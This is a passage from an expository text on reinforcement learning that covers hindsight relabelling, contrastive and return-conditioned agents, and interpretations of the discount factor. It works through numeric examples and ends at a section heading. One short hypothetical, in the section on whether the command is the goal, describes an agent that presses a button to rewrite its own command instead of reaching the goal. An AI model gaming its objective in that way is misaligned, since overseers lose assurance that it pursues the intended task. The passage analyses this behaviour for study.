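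The solution is to treat a failed run as a successful attempt at a different goal. After each run, the training procedure stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal replaced by the state in which the run ended. It recalculates the rewards for the second copy. If the target was 1111 and the run ended at 1010, the last step earned −1 for the original goal but earns 0 for the goal 1010. Q-learning can use both copies because it can learn about one goal from actions the agent took while pursuing another. A deep Q-learning agent could handle up to 13 switches without this relabelling and easily handled 50 with it.

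A simulated robot arm learned by the same method to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, and lift a box into the air. The goal was the desired position of the object. The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling, and none when trained with the same algorithm without relabelling. The most successful version relabelled each step with several states reached later in the run, not just the last one. On a real robot, the lifting policy worked in two of five trials, then in all five after the researchers retrained it with small errors added to the box position.

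### Learning which states follow which

Contrastive methods do without a reward signal. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic f(s,a,g) to tell real futures from random ones. The training procedure picks a state and an action from a recorded run, and pairs them with a state from later in the same run and with a random state from the records. (It picks near futures more often than distant ones, at a rate set by γ.) The critic learns to score the first pairing high and the second low. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best possible critic is

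f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g | s,a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s,a) is the probability of drawing g as the later state after action a, and p(g) is the probability of drawing it at random. Suppose Goal makes up 10% of random draws, 20% of the futures after walking on and 18% of the futures after waiting. The ratios are 2 and 1.8, so the policy, which learns to choose actions with high scores, walks on. The numerator is a Q-function for an agent rewarded for being at g, and dividing by p(g) doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

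However, this Q-function averages over runs with all sorts of commands, rather than describing an agent that always heads for g. At a fork, for example, the left road might be the short way to Goal and also the way to a market. If most of the commands that sent the agent left were for the market, few of those runs went on to Goal, and the critic may rate a longer road on the right more highly. Its estimates therefore partly reflect which goals the trainers set in the past. Eysenbach and colleagues' proof that the policy improves requires discarding runs whose actions would have been much more or less likely under the goal the agent reached than under the one it was given. Their main experiments kept these runs because discarding them could hurt performance.

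The contrastive agent succeeded less than half the time on two robot tasks with camera images, but the competing methods made no progress. *PRTS* (2026), a more recent system, builds on the same link between Q-values and the probability of reaching a goal.

Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024. With 64 layers instead of 4, a simulated humanoid spent 649 steps in 1,000 near its goal, up from 13. In a maze, the values of a 4-layer critic seemed to follow the straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while those of a 64-layer critic followed the path around it. Both critics had the same goal and training method, and only the knowledge had improved. The extra depth helped only when agents collected their own experience. With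 a fixed set of recordings, the 4-layer networks did best.

### Asking for a return

A user can also tell an agent how much reward to obtain. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning, and the Decision Transformer of 2021 applied it to recorded data, using the type of network behind most language models. *RvS* (2021) puts such agents and goal-conditioned ones in one framework, in which a network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and an outcome of the run.

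In training, that outcome is the total reward that followed. Afterwards the user enters a desired return, and the agent takes the actions that the network predicts. As rewards come in, the agent usually subtracts them from the target. With unlimited data, according to Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, the agent chooses action a with probability

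P(a | s, G) = P(a | s) × P(G | s,a) / P(G | s)

where G is the return that the user asks for and all the probabilities on the right come from the recorded runs.

Suppose a gamble yields 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while a safe option always yields 5. The records contain 1,000 runs, half of them gambles.

| Return requested | Recorded runs with that return | Agent's choice | Average payoff |
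|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50, all gambles | Gamble | 1 |
| 5 | 500, all safe | Safe option | 5 |
| 0 | 450, all gambles | Gamble | 1 |

If the user asks for 10, the agent always gambles, because only gambles were followed by 10. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, and it would still give 1 with more data, or if only one run in a hundred had been a gamble.

If the game has two rounds and the user asks for a total of 10, the formula makes the agent open with the safe option 85% of the time, since two safe choices also add up to 10. An observer might attribute the agent's gambling to a love of risk or a belief that gambles always win, but neither would explain this safe opening. The network has correctly learned which actions tend to come before a return of 10. The mistake is using this to choose actions, because it counts the times the gamble wins and ignores the times it loses.

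The agent that gambles when asked for 10 may only be taking the request literally, since someone who needed exactly 10 and had no use for less would gamble too. That doesn't explain another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Suppose a good option pays 1 nine times in ten and a bad option pays 1 one time in ten, but the recorded agent took the good one only 10% of the time. If the user asks for 1, the trained agent weights each option by how often it was taken times how often it paid 1. This gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the good option and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the bad one, so the agent picks each half the time. An agent that wanted 1 would always take the good option. Asking for 0, the only other return in the records, doesn't help, because the agent then chooses the bad option almost every time.

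### When does it work?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average shortfall between the requested return and the one the agent gets is at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

H is the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. ε is the highest probability that an action doesn't have its usual result, and α is the share of recorded runs, from any starting state, that achieved the requested return. The target also has to fall by each reward the agent receives. If nothing after the start is random, ε is 0, and an agent asked for the best possible return will get it, provided some recorded runs did. In the gamble, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. With the payoffs rescaled so that 10 becomes 1, the bound is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, which is too large to rule anything out.

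Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an exact condition for when an agent can reliably follow a command of any kind. With unlimited data, it can achieve the commanded outcome reliably if and only if the world appears to work the same way in the runs with that outcome as in all the runs. The gamble wins 10% of the time, but it won in every run that returned 10, so a return of 10 fails the condition. Reaching a place can also fail it, if some of the runs got there by luck. Paster and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because chance plays little part in them.

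Their fix, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups and trains the agent on the average return of each group. It chooses groups that help predict the agent's actions but not what the world does next. For the gamble, suitable groups would be the runs in which the agent gambled, which average 1, and the runs in which it played safe, which average 5. A user who asks for 5 gets the safe option, and no group is labelled 10.

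In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the best return-conditioned agent won 57% of its games and ESPER won 81%. Increasing the data from 5% of the records to all five million steps did not improve the return-conditioned agent's results. For Connect Four, Paster and colleagues give both 0.8 and 0.2 as that agent's best average result, but both are below ESPER's 0.99. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and its results can vary with the grouping it finds. Value-based learning is another remedy, because a Q-function averages over good and bad luck. A value-based method that Paster and colleagues tested also played their gambling game perfectly, but it won only 70% of its games of 2048.

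Return-conditioned agents have a further weakness, unrelated to luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that these agents cannot, in general, stitch partial runs together, even with unlimited data. Suppose every recorded run from Start stops at Key, and other runs go from Key to Goal. Temporal-difference learning passes the value of Goal back through Key to Start. A return-conditioned agent has no example to follow at Start, because no run from there earned a reward.

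### Asking for more than the records contain

If the user asks for a return of 20 in the gambling game, the formula divides zero by zero, because no recorded run returned 20. The network still produces an action, which depends on how it generalises from 0, 5 and 10. One network might treat 20 like the nearest recorded return and gamble, while another that fits the records equally well might play safe, so neither choice would be evidence of the agent's goal.

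Generalisation can also help. If three options always gave returns of 1, 2 and 3, a network that had learned to match higher requests with better options might sensibly take the third when the user asks for 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a simple enough network can use runs with low returns to learn about high ones, but their guarantees cover only returns that appear in the records. In long tasks, even an achievable return may be missing from the records. They describe a small deterministic game in which a useful request requires roughly 10^(H/2) recorded runs, where H is the number of steps, so a 20-step game would need about ten billion.

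### Is the command the goal?

The simplest view is that a goal-conditioned agent's goal is whatever command the user enters. If so, changing the command should redirect all of the agent's skill, even towards goals that were absent from training. If the user changes the command partway through a task, nothing of the old goal should remain in the agent. A policy whose only inputs are the current state and command satisfies this second prediction automatically, because it has no memory of the old command. A Decision Transformer also takes its earlier targets as input, so they could still influence its actions.

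Failure alone wouldn't refute this view, because an agent that scores 24% in an unfamiliar room may not know the way. Skilful behaviour in the wrong direction would be better evidence against it, as when Langosco and colleagues' agent dodged every obstacle and ran past the coin. If an agent told to reach the left side kept finding its way to the right, even around new obstacles, the command would not be its goal.

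A command is also only a list of numbers. The robot arm brings the box to a point because its training rewarded that. If the reward had been reversed, the same three coordinates could have made it keep the box away. The goal therefore depends on the trained response as well as the command. If the command counts as part of the state, Andrychowicz and colleagues' agents have a single fixed reward of −1 for every step after which the world doesn't match the command, and one could say that each agent has only ever had one goal, to make the two match.

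These two descriptions predict the same behaviour until the agent can change its own command. Suppose the command in the corridor is Goal, and a button at Start changes it to Start. Walking to Goal takes two steps, the first of which gives a reward of −1. Pressing the button makes the command match the agent's location immediately, with no penalty. An agent that wants to be at Goal would walk, while one that wants its location and command to match would press the button. The test requires an agent that understands the button, and how it learns about buttons could determine the result. Trainers reward pressing if they score each run by the latest command, but not if they score it by the original one. Hindsight experience replay keeps the goal the same throughout a run, so that training doesn't determine which the agent would do.

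### What stays the same under every command

The command specifies only part of what the agent does. For the robot arm, it gives the target position of the box. The reward of −1 per step favours speed under every command, and no command gives any weight to avoiding a vase in the way. A richer command can give the user more control over this behaviour. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the command can be a list of returns, one for each of several objectives.

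It is harder to establish whether the fixed part includes preferences. An agent that breaks vases on the shortest route to every destination may be indifferent to them. If it took longer routes on which it broke vases, under many different commands, that would suggest that it likes breaking them. The observer would still have to check that the agent knew about the shorter route, since a mistaken belief could produce the same detours.

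An agent's lack of skill can easily be mistaken for a preference. In Wang and colleagues' Princeton University paper, *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, a humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. The 4-layer agent fell because it lacked skill, not because it preferred falling. In a maze with a wall, 64-layer agents collapsed on the ground, but some of the 256-layer agents folded forward and vaulted over the wall. According to the paper, this got them to the goal faster than walking round. The training favoured early arrival and didn't penalise climbing, which is enough to explain the vault without a preference for vaulting. If the agents still vaulted where walking was quicker, that would be evidence of such a preference.

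Another source of evidence is how an agent behaves when its command is missing or meaningless, though an input that looks blank may still be a command. For the robot arm, three zeros are simply another position. For a return-conditioned agent, the natural equivalent of no command is to average over all the returns in the records. This reproduces the recorded behaviour, which in the example is gambling half the time. An agent with a built-in goal would instead head for the same result from many starting points and get round new obstacles on the way. If it only repeated the same movements, habit would be the better explanation.

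For the arms and humanoids, the evidence suggests that the goal is only partly separable. A user can change the destination without retraining, and the network's knowledge of how to reach places carries over to many destinations. But the tendencies to follow the command, to reach the destination quickly and to disregard everything else are in the network, and they remain when the user enters a new goal.

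### Instructions to language models

Language models that follow instructions partly fit this pattern. Richens and colleagues include instruction following in the goal-directed behaviour they study, and a user can give a model a new task by changing the prompt. But few instructions come with an exact test of success, like the distance between a box and its target. In training, people or other models often judge the replies by standards for tone, length or caution that apply to many instructions. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. Much of these models' behaviour is therefore meant to stay the same across prompts.

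It can also be unclear which part of the input is the command. A prompt may contain rules from a developer, a question from a user and a document with instructions of its own, and the model has to learn which of them to follow. The robot arm doesn't have this problem, because its goal is always in the same three entries of its input.

Paster and colleagues count conversation among the tasks in which chance matters, so a model that imitates conversations can also confuse luck with skill. Suppose a model learns to imitate sales conversations and a user asks for one that ends in a sale. If a reckless bluff worked once in the training data and failed nine times, the one success may lead the model to bluff. Training on the average result of each tactic would also count the nine failures.

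## Is the discount factor part of what an agent wants?

A goal-conditioned agent usually weighs delay the same way whatever goal a user enters. In most reinforcement learners, the discount factor γ sets this weighting, and it also makes the agent in the corridor walk on from Key instead of waiting.

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 after one step or a reward of 2 after ten steps. The first option is worth γ and the second 2γ¹⁰. They are equal when γ⁹ = 0.5, or γ ≈ 0.926.

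| γ | Value of 1 after one step | Value of 2 after ten steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1 after one step |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2 after ten steps |

The two agents have the same rewards and the same knowledge of the world but make opposite choices. Whether they want different things depends on what γ stands for.

### Four readings

In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish discounting that is part of the problem from discounting that a designer adds to the solution method. Each kind is commonly interpreted in two ways.

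If discounting belongs to the problem, γ may express impatience, meaning that the agent prefers to receive rewards sooner, like a lender who charges interest. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, or about 11% per step. On this reading, γ is part of what the agent wants, as the rewards are.

γ may instead express the risk that the run will end. Suppose that after each step there is a probability of 1 − γ that someone switches the agent off, whatever it does. The expected total of its rewards, without any discounting, then equals the discounted return. At γ = 0.9, the agent must survive nine more steps to get the larger reward than to get the smaller one, and it has only a 39% chance of surviving them. This agent takes the smaller reward because it believes it may be switched off, not because it minds waiting. If it learned that the risk had gone, it would wait for the 2,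 while an impatient agent would still take the 1. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant γ describes the risk badly if the risk depends on where the agent is or what it does.

The other two readings treat γ as a device. One purpose of this device is to keep sums of rewards finite. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does one that gets 2, so totals cannot rank them. With γ = 0.9, their discounted totals are 10 and 20.

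The discount factor γ is also used to make learning stable. Each round of exact Bellman updates reduces the largest error in a value table to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to shrink any starting error a hundredfold, but at 0.99 it can take 459. A lower γ also reduces the influence of distant, noisy rewards. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) describes a task on which the TD3 algorithm failed with any γ above 0.99, even though every run had a fixed length, so the total reward could not become infinite.

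Impatience and pessimism about the future are hard to tell apart from behaviour. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rewrites a lower discount factor γ′ as the original γ combined with altered dynamics, in which a share ε of the probability disappears at each step:

γ′ = γ(1 − ε), where ε = (γ − γ′)/γ

An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore acts like one with γ = 0.99 that expects a 9.1% chance of the run ending at every step. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the agent with γ = 0.99 could instead believe it has a 9.1% chance at each step of landing in a random state, where the odds of each destination don't depend on its current state or action. That possibility adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and the agent acts as if γ were 0.9.

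### Why a shorter horizon can help a learner

Engineers often get better results on a task by training with a lower discount factor, γ, than the one they care about. This suggests that γ is not only a preference, because if it were, changing it would change the task.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation γ is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The planning γ is a setting of the algorithm that finds the policy. The two should be equal when the model of the world is perfect, but a planner whose model is estimated from limited data may do better with a lower planning γ.

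A planner with a high discount factor γ has many more ways to be misled by errors in its model of the world. This resembles overfitting, where a flexible model fits the accidents of its data. When the rewards are fixed but the dynamics can be anything, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0 (barring ties), the one that takes the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible dynamics. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal once γ is high enough, as long as some states offer better rewards than others.

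Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ is at most

(γₑ − γ) R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( log(2·S·A·Π/δ) / 2n )

Here γₑ is the evaluation discount factor, R the largest possible reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, Π the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n the number of times each action appears in each state in the data. The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon, and it falls as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound is very loose. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while no policy can be worth more than 100R. The bound explains why an intermediate γ might be best, but it can't be used to find that γ.

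Jiang and colleagues tested planning in 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions each. The planner estimated each world from between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour, and they scored its policy in the true world with γₑ = 0.99. On average, the best planning γ was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern in a tree search that had an accurate model but little time. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations grew from 5,000 to 100,000.

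*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) also finds support for shorter horizons, especially when the agent sees only part of the state.

The effect extends to learners that have no model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that temporal-difference learning with a lower γ makes exactly the same updates as learning with γₑ, slightly larger rewards, a smaller step size and a penalty of

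λV(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to adding a penalty with weight λ = 0.05 and multiplying the rewards by 1.1. The penalty pulls value estimates towards zero, which limits the extreme estimates that small samples can produce. In tests on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids, when there was little data, learning with a lower γ gave more accurate estimates of the true values for γ = 0.99. A learner can therefore sometimes estimate long-term value better by using a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

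Amit and colleagues also trained TD3 on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored the results by total undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best at 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less experience. The benefit of lowering γ varied a lot between robots. In the grids, it was also smaller when the data covered the states unevenly, because the penalty hardly restrains the estimates for states that the learner rarely visits. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, point out a related drawback for planners that estimate a model: a lower γ acts like a prior belief that overrides the data most strongly where there is most data, while a statistician would want the opposite.

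### Discount factors in practice

In large systems, designers usually treat the discount factor γ as a setting to adjust. MuZero used 0.997 for Atari games and no discounting for chess, shogi and Go. Atari games can last for thousands of steps with rewards along the way, while a board game has one result at the end. The designers therefore had different learning problems to solve, and their choice of γ isn't evidence that MuZero is more patient in board games.

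OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a 2018 training run of OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. The system acted about 7.5 times a second, so the delay that halves a reward's weight rose from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, trained a family of policies with different discount factors and degrees of exploration, and learned which to use in each Atari game. Amit and colleagues also cite a 2018 method that adjusts γ by gradient descent during learning and considerably improved performance. *AdaGamma* (2026) makes the discount factor depend on the state.

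Designers also tend to judge the finished agent without discounting, by the final score of an Atari game or the total distance a robot has run. Amit and colleagues likewise reported undiscounted totals. A designer who trains with one γ and scores with another is using the training γ as a tool rather than as part of the goal.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Designers who don't care about delay could leave γ out. For a task that never ends, the natural replacement for total reward is the long-run average reward per step.

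Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after ten steps. Whichever it picks, it faces the same choice again ten steps after choosing. Always taking the 1 earns an average of 0.1 per step, compared with 0.2 for always taking the 2. The agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 1 every time, so it earns half of what it could.

A high enough γ gives the same answer as the average here. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every γ from some critical value up to 1. Every environment with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. In the example, the Blackwell optimal policy is to take the 2, and the critical value is 0.926. Above that, changing γ doesn't change what an optimal agent does, so there is little reason to regard γ as a preference.

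But the critical value depends on the environment. It would be 0.993 if the larger reward took 100 steps to arrive instead of ten. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out that a learner doesn't know the critical value in advance, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

Their main argument is that discounting often fails to define a best policy in endless tasks. The usual definition requires the best policy to have the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. A neural network that has to cover a huge number of states can represent only some policies, and perhaps none of them is best in every state. Suppose one policy is worth 5 from the first room of a building and 1 from the second, while another is worth 2 and 3. Neither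 is better in both rooms, so the definition doesn't rank them.

A designer could rank them by a weighted average over the rooms, but then has to choose the weights. Weighting by where the agent starts gives great importance to places it may never see again. Naik and colleagues consider it more sensible to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. In that case γ drops out. If the agent's present state follows these long-run frequencies, so does its state at every later step, and each future reward has the same average r̄. The weighted average of the discounted values is

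r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

For any γ, the policy with the highest weighted average also has the highest average reward. So γ is just a setting of the algorithm, and Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward directly.

Naik and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to tasks that end, where the total reward of a run is a good objective. They also accept that a designer with a reason to care about particular starting states could weight those states. Average reward also has a weakness, which Dewanto and Gallagher discuss. It is unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. In the corridor, an agent that walks to Goal and an agent that stands at Key forever both have a long-run average of 0, because a single reward of 1 averages to 0 over an endless run. Blackwell optimality does favour walking to Goal.

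None of this changes how a trained agent behaves. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximising the weighted average, and with γ = 0.9 it still picks the 1.

### Discounting derived from consistent preferences

Decision theorists have instead studied γ by asking which attitudes to delay a rational agent could have. The economist Tjalling Koopmans was the first to derive discounting from axioms, in 1960. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) extends this approach to agents that act under uncertainty.

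Pitis considers preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Four of his seven axioms are the usual conditions for expected utility. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that would produce the same behaviour. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for the next step in the same order before and after it takes the present action. The seventh makes events in the very distant future matter less and less. From these it follows that

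U(s,a) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′)]

where U(s,a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following some plan. The key step uses dynamic consistency. Since the agent ranks plans in the same order before and after acting, the two utility functions that describe those rankings can differ only in their unit and zero point. The change of unit is Γ and the shift of the zero point is R.

Pitis's equation looks like the Bellman equation, but the discount Γ can vary with the state and the action. It can even exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier theorists ruled that out by requiring a finite utility for every conceivable sequence, including one step repeated forever. Pitis replies that an agent doesn't need preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the same opening move repeatedly.

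Pitis also gives an example of preferences that no constant γ below 1 can represent. A person will walk along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but never climb back up. The paths have utilities of 100, 0 and 50, respectively. If γ is fixed at 0.9, the utilities of several walks that start on the high path imply −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. The walker's preferences don't seem irrational, so Pitis concludes that the problem is the constant γ.

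Bowling and colleagues reach a similar equation from preferences between histories. Their fifth axiom concerns what happens when the same step t comes before either of two futures, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The extra step multiplies the difference between the futures by γ(t), which must lie between 0 and 1. At γ(t) = 1, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely futures is delayed, even if it much prefers one of them. If the agent prefers some futures to others, its preferences determine γ(t) exactly and the reward up to its unit, so in this framework the discount factor is part of the goal.

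The axioms don't require impatience, though. Bowling and colleagues allow a γ of 1, and Pitis leaves the amount of discounting open as long as the weight on future rewards eventually shrinks toward zero. The axioms imply that consistent preferences include some rate of exchange between now and later, but they don't establish that 0.9 is a better rate than 0.99.

### A designer's device and an agent's preference

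An agent with γ = 0.9 that takes a reward of 1 over a reward of 2 ten steps later would wait if the later reward were 3, since 3 × 0.9¹⁰ is about 1.05. It trades size against delay at a steady rate, as an impatient person might. Telling it that its designer scores undiscounted totals would not change its choices, because it chooses using only the discounted values.

The same is true if the designer lowered γ because data were scarce. Jiang and colleagues' planners did best with a γ of about 0.5 in some conditions, although the stated goal was to do well at 0.99. A planner with γ fixed at 0.5 would keep turning down larger, later rewards however accurate its model became, so it really is impatient. A γ that the designer chose as a technical device can therefore still be a preference of the agent, just as an agent rewarded for fetching a coin can end up wanting to run to the right.

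A low γ can also hide other preferences. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values gaining information. In two tasks that require several observations before acting, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, because neither looked far enough ahead for the information to become useful. At 0.99, the agent that valued information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 higher in the other. An observer who saw them only at 0.9 would have concluded that they had the same goal.

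### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of mind

With a constant γ, a reward loses the same fraction of its value at every step. Most methods of inferring rewards assume this of people too, but as Skalse and Abate note, a large body of research suggests that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward t steps away by

1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets the degree of impatience. This weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

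With k = 1, a reward of 1 after one step is worth 0.5, and a reward of 2 after ten steps is worth 0.18, so the agent takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are 20 steps further away, they are worth 0.045 and 0.065, and the agent plans to take the larger one. But if it can choose again later, it changes its mind once the smaller reward is less than eight steps away. An agent with a constant γ never does this, because the larger reward arrives nine steps after the smaller one and so is always worth 2γ⁹ times as much.

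This preference reversal violates Pitis's axiom of dynamic consistency and makes it harder to say what the person wants. Someone who plans to save and then spends may have wanted to save and given in to temptation, or may have wanted to spend all along and made an unrealistic plan. Behaviour alone doesn't show which, for the same reason that it doesn't separate desires from mistakes in general.

A hyperbolic curve can also come from beliefs. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that an agent with no impatience would discount this way if it were unsure how dangerous its world is. If the agent's uncertainty about the risk per unit of time has an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving for a time t is 1/(1 + kt). Such an agent would also take the 1 when the choice is immediate and plan to wait for the 2 when both rewards are far off. But it wouldn't change its mind as the rewards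 came closer, because each step it survived would be evidence that the world is safer than it had assumed. After 20 steps, it would give itself a 95% chance of living to collect the smaller reward and a 68% chance for the larger, so it would still wait for the 2. A real change of mind is therefore evidence of a preference or a lapse, not of this belief.

Hyperbolic weights are also awkward for the standard theory because they add up to infinity. Naik and colleagues note that this limits their use to tasks that end.

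### Can an observer work out γ?

The preferences in Bowling and colleagues' theorem cover every pair of histories, including ones that could never occur, but an observer usually sees only what the agent does. Pitis proves that such an observer can explain an optimal agent's behaviour with any discount factor γ′ from 0 up to but not including 1. Inverting the Bellman equation with γ′ turns the agent's optimal utilities into a reward, and an agent with that reward and γ′ has the same optimal values and the same best policy as the original. The two agents can rank inferior policies differently, as the cliff example shows, but the difference doesn't show in their behaviour if they always act optimally. *Reward Tweaking* uses this freedom to learn a replacement reward that leads an agent with a short horizon to maximise the original total. This raised TD3's average score on one task from about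 3,200 to 3,400.

Economists face this problem when they study decisions such as when to replace an ageing engine. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) built on John Rust's work to show that people's choices don't determine their discount factor, even with unlimited data and known dynamics. For any γ, some set of utilities fits the choices perfectly. To calculate the utilities, an economist has to assume γ, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the utility of one action in every state.

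In the corridor, the traveller and the clock-watcher both walk on from Key 71% of the time (with β = 10), because each values walking on at 0.09 more than waiting. For the traveller, that difference depends on its γ of 0.9. The clock-watcher minds only waiting, so it would act the same whatever its γ. An observer who sees only how often an agent walks on from Key therefore can't tell what its γ is.

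To narrow down the discount factor, the observer needs to know something about the reward. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) studies what economists call an exclusion restriction. The observer assumes that two situations lead to different futures but are equally enjoyable to the person at the time, so any difference in choices must come from the future. Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a restriction on a hard-to-interpret mixture of present and future values, whereas Abbring and Daljord restrict the immediate utility directly.

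In the corridor, the observer might assume that walking on and waiting bring the same immediate reward of 0, and that only Goal is rewarded, with 1. Walking on from Key is then worth γ and waiting a step first is worth γ², so

γ − γ² = 0.09

This rules out the clock-watcher, but the equation has two solutions for γ, 0.9 and 0.1. A very impatient agent hardly cares about the delay because the reward is worth so little to it either way. Abbring and Daljord's restriction can also leave more than one candidate. Here, a second observation is enough to tell them apart. If the agent could also wait at Start, it would walk on 69% of the time with a γ of 0.9 and 52% with a γ of 0.1.

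Another approach is to assign a prior probability to each possible value of γ and update it on the agent's behaviour. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis allow for this, although in the simplest version of their method they assume γ is known. This approach always produces an answer, but where several pairs of reward and γ fit the behaviour equally well, the data cannot change their relative odds, so the answer depends on the prior.

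### What a wrong γ does to an inferred reward

If the agent's true discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ′, inverting the Bellman equation gives

r′(s) = r(s) + (γ − γ′) E[V(s′)]

The error is a fraction of the value of what comes next, so an observer who thinks the agent is more short-sighted than it is will mistake some of its means for ends. The table shows this for the traveller, whose true γ is 0.9. The last column describes a new agent that an engineer trains on the inferred reward. This agent also has a γ of 0.9, and it can wait at Key.

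| Assumed γ | Reward at Start | Reward at Key | Reward at Goal | New agent at Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1 | Waits forever |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Walks on |
| 0.95 | −0.045 | −0.05 | 1 | Walks on |

In the first row, waiting forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 to the new agent, while walking on is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. If the engineer also gave the new agent a γ of 0.7, waiting would be worth 0.67 and walking on 0.9, so it would go to Goal as the traveller does. An inferred reward reliably reproduces the agent's behaviour only when combined with the discount factor the observer used to infer it, so a description that gives the reward without γ is incomplete.

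### Discounting in language model training

Developers who train language models to reason usually set γ to 1. In the standard set-up, each step is one token (a word or part of a word), and a reward arrives when the answer is complete. An answer can be thousands of tokens long. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away would have 0.004% of its full weight, so the first tokens of a long answer would get almost no credit for a correct result.

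DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its model by sampling a group of answers to each question and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, with no discount and no value function. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a system that does have a value function but also uses no discount (γ = 1).

Some developers discount on purpose. Moonshot AI (2025) trained Kimi-Researcher, a model that searches the web over many steps, with a reward that shrinks by a factor of γ for each step between an action and the end of the run. Moonshot did this to favour shorter successful searches. If γ were 0.95, the first action would get 60% of the reward when ten steps followed it and 21% when thirty did. Here γ reflects the designers' preference for shorter searches, much as a penalty for each step would.

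Even when γ is 1, training can affect how long a model's answers are. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the method used for DeepSeek-R1, which divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length. If a wrong answer has a total penalty of 1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers tend to grow longer. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, this growth largely stopped. An observer might have attributed the long wrong answers to unusual patience, but the cause was the division by length, which is unrelated to γ.

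## Can a means become an end in a learner?

As long as an agent's reward function and discount factor stay fixed, experience can change its estimate of a key's value but not its goals. Many people, however, seem to take up an activity for the money or the company and come to love it for itself.

### The strict view

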